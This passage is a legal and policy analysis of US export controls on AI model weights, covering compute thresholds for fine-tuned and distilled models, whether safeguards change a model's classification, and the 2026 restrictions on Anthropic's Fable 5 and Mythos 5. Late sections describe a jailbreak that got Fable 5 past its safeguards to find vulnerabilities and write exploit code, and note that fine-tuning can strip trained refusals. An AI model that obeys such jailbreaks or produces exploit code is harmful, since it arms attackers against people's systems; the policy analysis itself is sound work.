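BIS also wanted to spare closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The entry's Note 2 put this in terms of compute. It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If N* is that number of operations, the entry covered a closed model with no published ancestor only if

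training operations ≥ the higher of 10²⁶ and N*

The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. BIS specified that N* should not fall when training methods became more efficient, so that a model would not become controlled again. An exporter could rely on published guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification.

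This exclusion was only a rough test of capability because it was based on training compute. A closed model worse than the best open model could still be covered if its developer had trained it inefficiently and used more than N* operations, while an unusually efficient closed model could be excluded even if it was better than any open model.

### The allowance for closed models built on published weights

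Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result private. If the base model's training compute had counted toward the total, even a slightly modified version of a large open model would have been subject to a worldwide license requirement, although anyone could download nearly the same model. Note 1 to the entry therefore allowed a limited amount of additional training without triggering that requirement.

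Summaries of the rule give different limits. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent, whichever is higher. The regulatory text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulatory text takes precedence. The entry's only 10 percent test is for distillation, which may explain the confusion.

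It is harder to determine what the 25 percent is a percentage of. The text refers to "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", which could mean either the Note 2 that excludes weaker closed models or the Technical Note 2 that defines an operation. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats the percentage as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, which is close to N*, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes it as a share of "the total training" operations.

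ArentFox Schiff's reading is probably the better one. BIS called the other provision a technical note, and its introduction to the rule uses "Note 2" for the exclusion of weaker models. The fixed figure also happens to be a quarter of 10²⁶, which suggests that the drafters meant to allow a quarter of whichever threshold was in force. On this reading, the limit is

additional training ≤ the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × N*

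The choice matters most when a company starts from a small or old open model. Under the Perkins Coie reading, heavy further training of such a model could quite easily exceed 25 percent of the total compute. But Note 2 would often exclude the new model anyway, because its total would still be less than N*.

The limit applied to training on top of published weights. If one company added 8 × 10²⁵ operations and privately passed the resulting model to another, which added the same amount, the second company would presumably have had to count 1.6 × 10²⁶. If the first company published its version, the second could count only its own 8 × 10²⁵.

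No such allowance existed for closed base models. If someone obtained closed weights and fine-tuned them, even briefly, the base model's full training compute counted toward the new model's total.

### Weights made abroad

The foreign direct product rule for weights, section 734.9(l), let BIS apply the entry to models made abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, which at the time covered most large training runs worldwide. The student model in the example above, trained on Nvidia chips in a foreign country, would have needed a US license to leave that country.

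In a note to section 734.9(l), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the foreign weights specified in 4E091 included any altered after the original training, for example by fine-tuning or quantization. BIS explained that making these changes on hardware outside its list would not affect whether the weights were subject to the EAR. A lab that trained a model on covered chips therefore could not claim that quantizing it on ordinary processors had ended its connection to US technology.

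The summary on Mondaq gives the provision a broader reading, in which modifying foreign weights on covered chips was enough to bring the weights under the EAR. This would matter for a model trained entirely on Chinese chips and then quantized on American ones. The note's wording allows that reading, but BIS's explanation addressed only the reverse case, and BIS never had to apply either reading.

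### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. One company fine-tunes it privately with another 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 7.5 percent of the original run. A second company uses 6 × 10²⁵, or 15 percent. Both would be very large fine-tuning runs. Total training compute is 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first company's model and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for the second's, so both exceed the basic 10²⁶ threshold.

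If the base is the most advanced published model, and no published method could match it with less compute, N* is 4 × 10²⁶. Neither fine-tuned model falls below N*, so the exclusion for weaker closed models does not apply and both companies need the allowance. A quarter of N* is 10²⁶, which is higher than the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵. Both companies are under the limit, so neither would have needed a license under 4E091. The Perkins Coie reading gives the same answer, with slightly higher limits.

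With the mistaken 10 percent figure, the limit would be 4 × 10²⁵. The first company would be within it, but the second would wrongly conclude that it needed permission to send its model anywhere in the world.

The answer also depends on N*. If the base's developer had trained it wastefully and published methods could match it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵ and only the first company would be free of the license requirement. If published methods could match it with 10²⁶ operations or less, the fixed figure would apply and the entry would cover both models. Neither company could work this out from its own records, because the answer would depend on a judgment by BIS or the expert bodies about somebody else's model.

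### How safety laws treat the same model

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have also had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and their safety laws offer other ways of counting training compute. These laws impose duties such as documenting a model, publishing a plan for managing its risks or reporting serious incidents, but none requires a company to get permission to send weights abroad.

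The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes someone else's model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the company's own training uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model. A third of 4 × 10²⁶ is about 1.33 × 10²⁶, so neither company in the example becomes a provider. The original developer keeps its own duties.

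The Commission's test and Perkins Coie's reading of the American rule set the same limit on additional training. Additional training that makes up more than 25 percent of the total, itself included, is also more than one third of the original run. For an original run of 3 units, the limit is 1 unit under either test. ArentFox Schiff's reading depends on the best published model instead, so it can give a different result when the base is some other model.

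The Commission also covered cases where the modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute. If the base model has systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, the modifier's compute is instead compared with one third of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in that category. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and both companies used well over that amount. Downstream users can therefore become regulated providers because the original developer did not disclose its training compute.

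California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Both fine-tuned models appear to meet this definition because of the computing power used to train their base. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. The two companies used only 3 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations themselves, so they are probably not frontier developers. Counting the original run towards their totals would make every small firm that adjusted a large open model a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the law's reference to computing power that the developer "has used".

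SB 53 also requires a company that is already a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, regardless of how much compute the modification used. This could include a version with an important modification that took relatively little compute.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought its approach close to California's, so the example should have the same result under both laws. The version that the legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. Like the distillation note in 4E091, that provision reflected the fact that a student model's own training run may be a poor measure of what it can do. However, it used the student's computing cost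 to determine coverage and did not add the teacher's operations to the student's total.

| Rule | Main comparison | Fine-tune with 3 × 10²⁵ | Fine-tune with 6 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (export rule, removed November 2026) | Additional training against a quarter of N*, here 10²⁶ | No license needed | No license needed |
| EU guidelines (safety) | Additional training against a third of the base's compute, here 1.33 × 10²⁶ | Not a new provider | Not a new provider |
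| California SB 53 (safety) | Total compute against 10²⁶, and the company's own compute against the same figure | Frontier model, but the company is probably not a frontier developer | Same |
| New York RAISE Act (safety, from January 2027) | Similar to California | Probably the same as California | Probably the same as California |

If the base were closed and the developer licensed its weights to the two companies, the EU result would not change, and California's probably would not either. Under 4E091, both models would have needed a license or a license exception to leave the country, unless a stronger published model had raised N* above their totals. An export rule has more reason than a safety law to distinguish between open and closed base models, because exporting a fine-tune of a closed model gives the recipient weights it could not otherwise get, while exporting a fine-tune of an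 open model gives it only the changes.

### Is compute a good measure of a derived model?

BIS chose compute as its measure based on research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute generally perform better. That evidence comes from models trained from scratch on broad data, and it supports using compute to sort base models into rough classes. It is much weaker evidence of how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model, because that difference depends largely on the content of the additional training data.

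Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights, all used in every prediction, on a billion tokens of specialised text takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Even the lowest limit under the 4E091 allowance, 2.5 × 10²⁵, would permit more than 4,000 such runs. The operation count would be the same whether a run taught the model to write better advertising copy or to find flaws in industrial control software. BIS's example of a dangerous model was one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, where much of the concern comes from the subject of the data.

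DeepSeek's R1 shows that further training can improve a model cheaply. The Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025 after further training an existing base model, V3. DeepSeek later said that this further training cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training V3. On a set of problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, R1 solved about 80 percent and V3 about 39 percent. Cost is only a rough substitute for operations, and skill at mathematics is not dangerous in itself. Still, further training at about 5 percent of the base model's training cost produced a much more capable model, and 5 percent is far below both the American and the European limits.

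#### Distillation and the ten percent test

DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to fine-tune several smaller open-weight models. One of these, a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights, then solved roughly 56 percent of the same mathematics problems, more than V3, which has 671 billion weights. The Qwen model gained much of R1's skill at this kind of problem despite being a tiny fraction of its size, and DeepSeek had to repeat almost none of the compute used to train R1.

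The distillation note in 4E091 was meant to address this, but it would probably have missed the models distilled from R1 even if R1's weights had been closed. The test was whether more than ten percent of all training operations used the teacher's data. Labs often start with a student model already trained on trillions of tokens, so fine-tuning it on 800,000 answers accounts for well under one percent of its total training operations. A lab could also avoid the note by combining answers from a dozen unrelated closed models, keeping each one's share below ten percent, or by publishing the answers before training on them.

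A model could also be controlled for no good reason. Suppose a company trains a small model from scratch to sort customer complaints, and 11 percent of the training operations use examples from a closed teacher model. The company would have to add all of the teacher's training operations, perhaps 2 × 10²⁶, to its own count and treat the complaint sorter as a frontier model. At 9 percent, it would add nothing. The company would also need to know the teacher's training compute, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Unlike the Commission, BIS provided no substitute figure for companies that could not find this out.

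#### Inheriting the whole count

Fine-tunes of closed base models raise a similar problem. Because 4E091 counted the original training run in full, with no allowance, a version that its developer had cut down to translate legal documents would have had the same status as the most capable version. So would a version trained specifically to remove dangerous knowledge. Additional training could only raise the count, even when it was meant to make the model less dangerous and did so.

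Counting the base model's training compute toward a fine-tuned model is sensible as a presumption. Whoever holds the fine-tuned weights may be able to recover much of the base's ability with further training, and a rule that ignored the base would let an exporter escape control by making a trivial change. But 4E091 gave exporters no direct way to rebut the presumption by showing that a derived model had lost the abilities that concerned BIS. The rule also placed a burden on cloud companies. BIS told them to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered outside the partner countries wanted help training a model covered by 4E091. Because a fine-tune inherited the base's count, even a very small job could have raised that warning if the customer held the weights of a large closed base.

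Compute has practical advantages. A company that adjusts a small model can tell immediately that the controls do not affect it, and the count does not depend on which questions a tester asks. These are good reasons to use compute to choose which base models to examine more closely, but weaker reasons to let it decide the status of a derived model, because a few additional operations can have a large effect. The Commission's approach has some of the same weakness, but the Commission calls its one-third test indicative and ties it to the broader question of whether the model has changed significantly. BIS, by contrast, wrote its percentages into the control list as fixed limits.

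### Non-enforcement and removal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, including its control on model weights, while the formal rescission was pending.

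BIS gave three reasons in its announcement: the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. The last reason concerns the country limits on chip exports, which had drawn most of the protest from industry and US allies. None of the three is a criticism of how 4E091 counted fine-tuning or distillation.

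The formal rescission took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear during this time whether parts of the rule that had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance were still valid. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations, but unused, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It would not have achieved what the department wanted anyway, because the June restrictions covered hosted access, which the Diffusion Rule had deliberately left uncontrolled.

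BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026, through its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mostly concerns foreign data centers and advanced chips. In the rule's summary, BIS says that the removal formalizes the May 2025 decision and that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". BIS kept a few of the Diffusion Rule's provisions on chips, such as a license exception for chip manufacturing, but not its controls on model weights. As of December 2026, a company that sends a closed model abroad no longer has to count training operations for BIS, though it may still have to count them for European or Californian regulators.

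## Whether safeguards can change a model's legal classification

Safeguards do not change a model's classification under a control list entry that depends only on technical parameters. They can matter under an end-use control or an is-informed letter, because BIS must then judge how likely a prohibited user is to get something useful. Drafters can also write a list entry to exclude disabled or reduced capabilities, as they have for encryption and, less successfully, for chips.

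### The effect under each type of control

Whether ECCN 4E091 covered a model depended on how many operations it was "trained utilizing", as quoted by JD Supra. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not bring it below the threshold, and adding classifiers outside the weights did not change the count. Any new entry based on compute would work the same way unless it included an exception. Under an entry based on a test of dangerous skills, the result would depend on whether the testers left the safeguards on, turned them off or tried to bypass them.

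An end-use control depends partly on what the exporter knows. Strong classifiers give a developer some reason to believe that its model won't help a customer design a missile. They do not excuse a transfer to a user the developer knows is prohibited, even if that user only wants help with payroll. Monitoring can also trigger a license requirement, for example if the developer learns from its logs that a customer works for a weapons laboratory. The developer can't safely avoid that requirement by choosing not to check the logs.

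BIS has more freedom when it writes an is-informed letter. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 data-center rule lets BIS require a license for items that present an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a restricted end use. Section 744.22(b), which Commerce cited in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, has much the same wording. Identity checks and good security for the weights make diversion less likely. Classifiers do little to stop a forbidden user from opening an account under a false name, but they limit what that user can do with the model.

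Evidence that safeguards have failed can likewise count against a developer. According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, the June letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown says the letter can be read narrowly, as a response to the models' offensive outputs rather than a claim of jurisdiction over AI models in general. On that reading, better safeguards would address BIS's concern. But section 744.22(b) sets no standard for safeguards, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its own are good enough.

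#### Three models to compare

The older list entries lead to different results for different kinds of safeguard. Suppose that a developer offers three general-purpose models:

- a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers behind classifiers;
- a refusing model, whose weights the developer hands over after training it to decline dangerous requests;
- a filtered model, whose weights the developer also hands over, but which never saw the most dangerous material because the developer left it out of the training data.

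The EAR generally exclude published weights, with or without safeguards. The comparison therefore applies only if the developer sends the weights privately or a future rule covers published weights.

### Encryption that stays locked

ECCN 5A002 covers many products that use strong encryption to keep data confidential. Manufacturers often build one device for every market and activate the encryption only for certain customers. The current wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). The entry covers a product if its encryption is usable, is already active, or can be activated "by any means other than secure 'cryptographic activation'". This part of the entry therefore doesn't cover a product whose encryption is inactive and can be activated only by secure cryptographic activation,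 even though the product contains all the encryption code.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, the mechanism that locks a product's encryption must come from the manufacturer and be unique to a single unit or customer. A license key based on a serial number would qualify, as would a digitally signed certificate. If the mechanism is secure, the control list entry covers the product only once someone activates the encryption. Otherwise, the entry covers it from the start. The list also covers a "cryptographic activation token", an item made to turn an uncovered product into a covered one, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by shipping the device and the key separately.

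Other encryption exemptions have depended on how hard it is to change the product. A 2012 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list exempted certain smart cards if their restricted encryption "cannot be reprogrammed for any other use". A current exemption for some connected industrial devices requires, in BIS's words, that the encryption "cannot easily be changed by the user".

The hosted model fits this precedent best. Its developer controls the lock and can lift it for one vetted customer through an account setting, much as a manufacturer issues a license key. The customer is also further from the locked capability than the owner of a locked router, who has the hardware. However, a jailbreak is activation that the developer did not authorise, and if a universal jailbreak were in circulation, it would be hard to call the lock secure. BIS's guidance gives examples of locks but no measure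 of their strength, so drafters who borrowed this wording for models would have to decide how much effort a jailbreak must take for the lock to pass the test.

The refusing model would probably fail because, in the language of 5A002, someone can activate the capability by means other than a secure activation. Its refusals are the same in every copy, and the holder can wear them down by fine-tuning, without a key from the developer. The comparison would be different if the developer sent encrypted weights and kept the key. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* includes decryption keys and passwords in "access information", and an exporter who knowingly gives someone the key to controlled technology may need the same authorisation as for the technology itself.

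The filtered model is more like a router without encryption. A buyer could install encryption, but BIS does not classify a router by software that its owner might add later. The analogy weakens if the model can infer some of the missing material from the rest of its training data, because a router without encryption code has no comparable ability.

There is also reason to be cautious about applying the precedent to AI models at all. Strong encryption is available in free software around the world, so breaking the lock on one device gives its owner little they couldn't already get. A model might have a much rarer ability, and BIS could reasonably demand a stronger lock for it.

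### Chips sold below a threshold

In October 2022 BIS created ECCN 3A090 for advanced AI chips. As ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out, the entry was limited to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips. A covered chip also had to reach a processing score of 4,800, calculated as

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

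Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second and could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a processing score of 4,992, so it met both conditions. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told AI Business, in *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, that the hardware ensured the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate, so a limit that customers could undo in software would not have exempted the A800.

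The A800 was lawful to sell to China without a license for about a year. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical tests in 3A090. BIS dropped the transfer-rate test, so the A800's unchanged score of 4,992 brought it under the entry. Fortune (2023) described the rule as an attempt to stop sales of Nvidia's altered chips. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the corresponding version of the more powerful H100, which suggests that good engineers could work around the slower connections.

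Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a much lower processing score, about 2,368, which put it below the thresholds in the revised entry. But it could read from its own memory faster than an H100, which is valuable for running large models. BIS responded by sending Nvidia the is-informed letter of April 2025 rather than rewriting the entry again. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. Three months later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses.

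Until BIS decided that the remaining performance mattered, a chip with reduced performance was acceptable if it met the written test and its buyer could not undo the reduction.

The words "programmable to have" are a serious problem for the refusing model, since its holder can restore the dangerous capability with modest further training. The filtered model more plausibly counts as a reduced version. Like the A800 and H20, it could still lose its status if testers found that what remained was dangerous in a way the original threshold had missed. A rule for models would also need to limit the word "programmable", because with enough data and computing power, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything, and at some point the work amounts to building a new model.

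The chip entry is a weaker precedent than the encryption entry for counting safeguards in a hosted model's classification. Connecting an A100 to a slow network did not make it an A800, and by the same reasoning, running classifiers on a server does not turn the model behind them into a less capable one. However, 3A090 applies to moving a chip, and customers who rent a chip's computing power never receive the chip. BIS deals with those customers through a separate end-use control, section 744.24.

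### Software for breaking into computers

ECCN 4D004 covers software "specially designed" or modified to produce or deliver intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The entry concerns the same kind of ability that made Mythos 5 contentious. The EAR's definition of "specially designed" includes an item that, as a result of its development, has properties "peculiarly responsible for" the function in the entry. Another part of the definition generally excludes software that its makers developed for general purposes. Classification therefore depends mainly on why and how the makers built the software, and much less on how well it performs.

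Safeguards are largely irrelevant to the classification of a general-purpose model. Such a model would probably fall outside 4D004 whether or not it was hosted, trained to refuse, or filtered. Training in refusals or leaving out exploit code would be useful evidence that the developer did not build the model to attack computers, but the developer would rarely need that evidence.

If a company fine-tunes a model to write exploits and then adds refusals or puts it behind classifiers, the model still has the properties the company deliberately gave it. Removing safeguards also carries some risk. If a developer trains away a model's refusals so that security researchers can use it to write exploits, BIS could argue that the developer has "modified" it for that purpose, even though the base model was not covered. A developer that only leaves some classifiers off can answer that argument better,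 since it has not modified the model.

Entry 4D004 has one exemption that depends on limits built into a product. Programs that install updates can resemble programs that deliver malicious code, because both put new instructions on someone else's computer. The entry therefore exempts software "specially designed and limited to" providing updates if it works only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator and does not leave intrusion software behind. A tool that could also install code secretly would not be "limited to" this use. By analogy, a hosted exploit-writing model might deserve an exemption if it worked only on systems whose owners had agreed to testing. The analogy would not cover the refusing model, because its new holder could remove the limit.

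BIS also considers the recipient. License Exception ACE allows exports of these tools to most countries without an individual license, with tighter conditions for some government users. Exporters cannot use it if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's authorisation. Classifiers and monitoring could help a developer meet this condition but would not change the tool's ECCN.

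### Underlying capability or the product as delivered

There are two general positions on how a new rule should treat safeguards. One is to classify a model by its underlying capability, meaning what it could do with the safeguards gone. The other is to classify the product as the customer receives it. The difference is easier to see with numbers. Let s(M, B) be the highest score that a recipient of model M could get on a test of dangerous skills after spending up to B on jailbreaks, fine-tuning or other changes. A rule based strictly on the delivered product would cover a model if

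s(M, 0) ≥ T

where T is the threshold. This would be a poor rule for weights, because it ignores everything that happens after delivery. A better version would set B at what a determined recipient could plausibly spend.

In an invented example, T is 50 and all three models score 10 as delivered. A recipient with $10,000 might raise the hosted model to 20 with jailbreaks, the refusing model to 80 by fine-tuning, and the filtered model to 30 by training it on some of the missing material. The better version of the delivered-product rule covers only the refusing model. A rule based on underlying capability also covers the hosted model, because it would score 80 if its developer removed the safeguards. The disagreement is therefore about hosted models, and about who must be able to remove a safeguard before the law should ignore it.

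#### The case for underlying capability

Safeguards can disappear quickly if the developer switches off its classifiers or someone else gets the weights. If BIS classified the weights by what they can do without safeguards, losing the safeguards would not change their legal status. That status would also be predictable, because a developer could settle it before release and a later jailbreak would not change it.

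Customers of a hosted service cannot remove its classifiers. If the developer later removes them for a foreign customer, a rule can take effect at that moment, as 5A002 does when someone activates locked encryption. The risk of theft is a good reason to require better security for the weights, but a weak reason to require a license for customers who only send questions, because thieves would ignore the requirement.

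Predictability is a stronger argument, though it favours compute thresholds more than capability tests, because two laboratories may disagree about what a model could do after skilled people had tried to remove its safeguards. Clear thresholds also protect exporters less than they seem to, since BIS can impose a license requirement by sending an is-informed letter. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to satisfy the published thresholds and still needed a license to export it.

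#### The case for the product as delivered

Customers of a hosted model don't receive its weights, so a rule that treats them as if they held the weights regulates a transfer that hasn't happened. BIS's 2014 advice on hosted software is consistent with this. The developer can also correct some mistakes by repairing a classifier or closing an account, but it can't recall weights it has already sent abroad.

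Safeguards such as classifiers cost money to run, and they annoy customers when they block innocent requests. If a product needs the same license with or without strong safeguards, export law gives its developer no reason to add them.

One objection is that developers may build whatever satisfies the test. Nvidia kept the A800 under the export limit by lowering one specification and leaving the processing score unchanged. An AI company could similarly train its classifiers to block the questions examiners usually ask while missing others that are just as dangerous. It could also weaken the classifiers after the examination without sending anything across a border. BIS now makes independent testing in the United States a condition of its more lenient review of certain chip exports to China, but a chip's hardware stays the same after the test. A hosted model's safeguards can change, so someone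 would have to keep checking them for as long as the developer offered the model.

#### Separate rules for weights and access

It makes more sense to classify a model by its underlying capability when its weights are transferred, and by the delivered product when users only have hosted access. For example, if a developer copies its hosted model to a server in London, BIS could classify that transfer by what the weights can do without classifiers. A Londoner who then uses the service could fall under a separate access rule that takes the classifiers into account. BIS already treats the movement of chips separately from remote access to them, but its legal authority to regulate hosted models this way is doubtful.

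The developer should get little or no credit for trained refusals when it transfers the model's weights. It should get more for filtering the training data if testers have tried to teach the model the missing material and found it difficult. For hosted access, it would be better to consider safeguards in a license exception than in the classification. BIS could make the exception conditional on active classifiers, customer checks and quick reporting of serious jailbreaks. A developer whose safeguards failed would lose the exception until it repaired them, but the classification of the weights would stay the same.

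## How the US government treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the same license requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that differed in their safeguards. Two weeks later it lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but only for a list of approved users. Four days after that it lifted the remaining requirements on both versions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent each decision to Anthropic in a letter, and the wording became public mainly through reporters who obtained copies.

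### The executive order and the release

The government was already working on a process for new models when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework was due by August 1 (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), developers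 could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

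Anthropic staged its own releases. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company first shared a Mythos model with a limited group in April, warning that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for wider distribution. By early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defence. On June 9 the company released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public.

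Anthropic says that before the release it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. An anonymous person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). The order's framework did not exist yet, so it is unclear what form any approval took.

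Relations between Anthropic and the administration were poor for other reasons. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was still fighting that designation in court.

### The Amazon report

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed the safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about the flaw, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had calls with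 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a similar but harsher account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. By this account, the administration turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

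Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted Anthropic that same Friday. If officials had not raised the jailbreak earlier, Anthropic had less than a day to respond before receiving the license requirement. Sacks's account that Anthropic refused a request could still be true, but refusing within hours, on verbal evidence, would be less damning than refusing after several days of discussion.

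### The letter of June 12

Anthropic received the first letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted its main instruction in a story that News Times also ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to the Miami Herald, the letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

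The requirement did not cover Americans using Fable 5 inside the United States. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both products for everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. One user, Charlie Bullock, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he was using the model at five o'clock and it was offline by eight.

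Lutnick cited both the power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which are described earlier. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim-control power before. On section 744.22(b), Reuters reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The letter stated this risk but, as Harvard Law Review notes, did not say which military-intelligence uses the two models would make possible.

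The letter's scope is also hard to connect with that ground. Section 744.22 concerns users from particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide, to civilians as well as intelligence officers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly contrasts the letter with past practice, in which Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

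The best defence of the worldwide scope is that an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in any country. That would be a reason to make foreign customers prove who they are, but it is a poor reason to require a license for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whom the company could already identify. Rozenshtein warned that shutting them out could keep some of the people best able to fix the problem from working on it.

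Lutnick's instruction did not distinguish between the two products, although the jailbreak explains only the restriction on Fable 5. Fable 5 users had to get around the classifiers to reach the blocked cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic allowed Mythos 5 partners to use many of those abilities. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners with overly close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Better classifiers on Fable 5 would not have addressed that concern. If both reports are right, Commerce used one license requirement to address both a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and a doubtful choice of recipients for Mythos 5.

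### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic complied with the letter but disputed its basis in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. One of those models was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no similar export control (Fortune, 2026).

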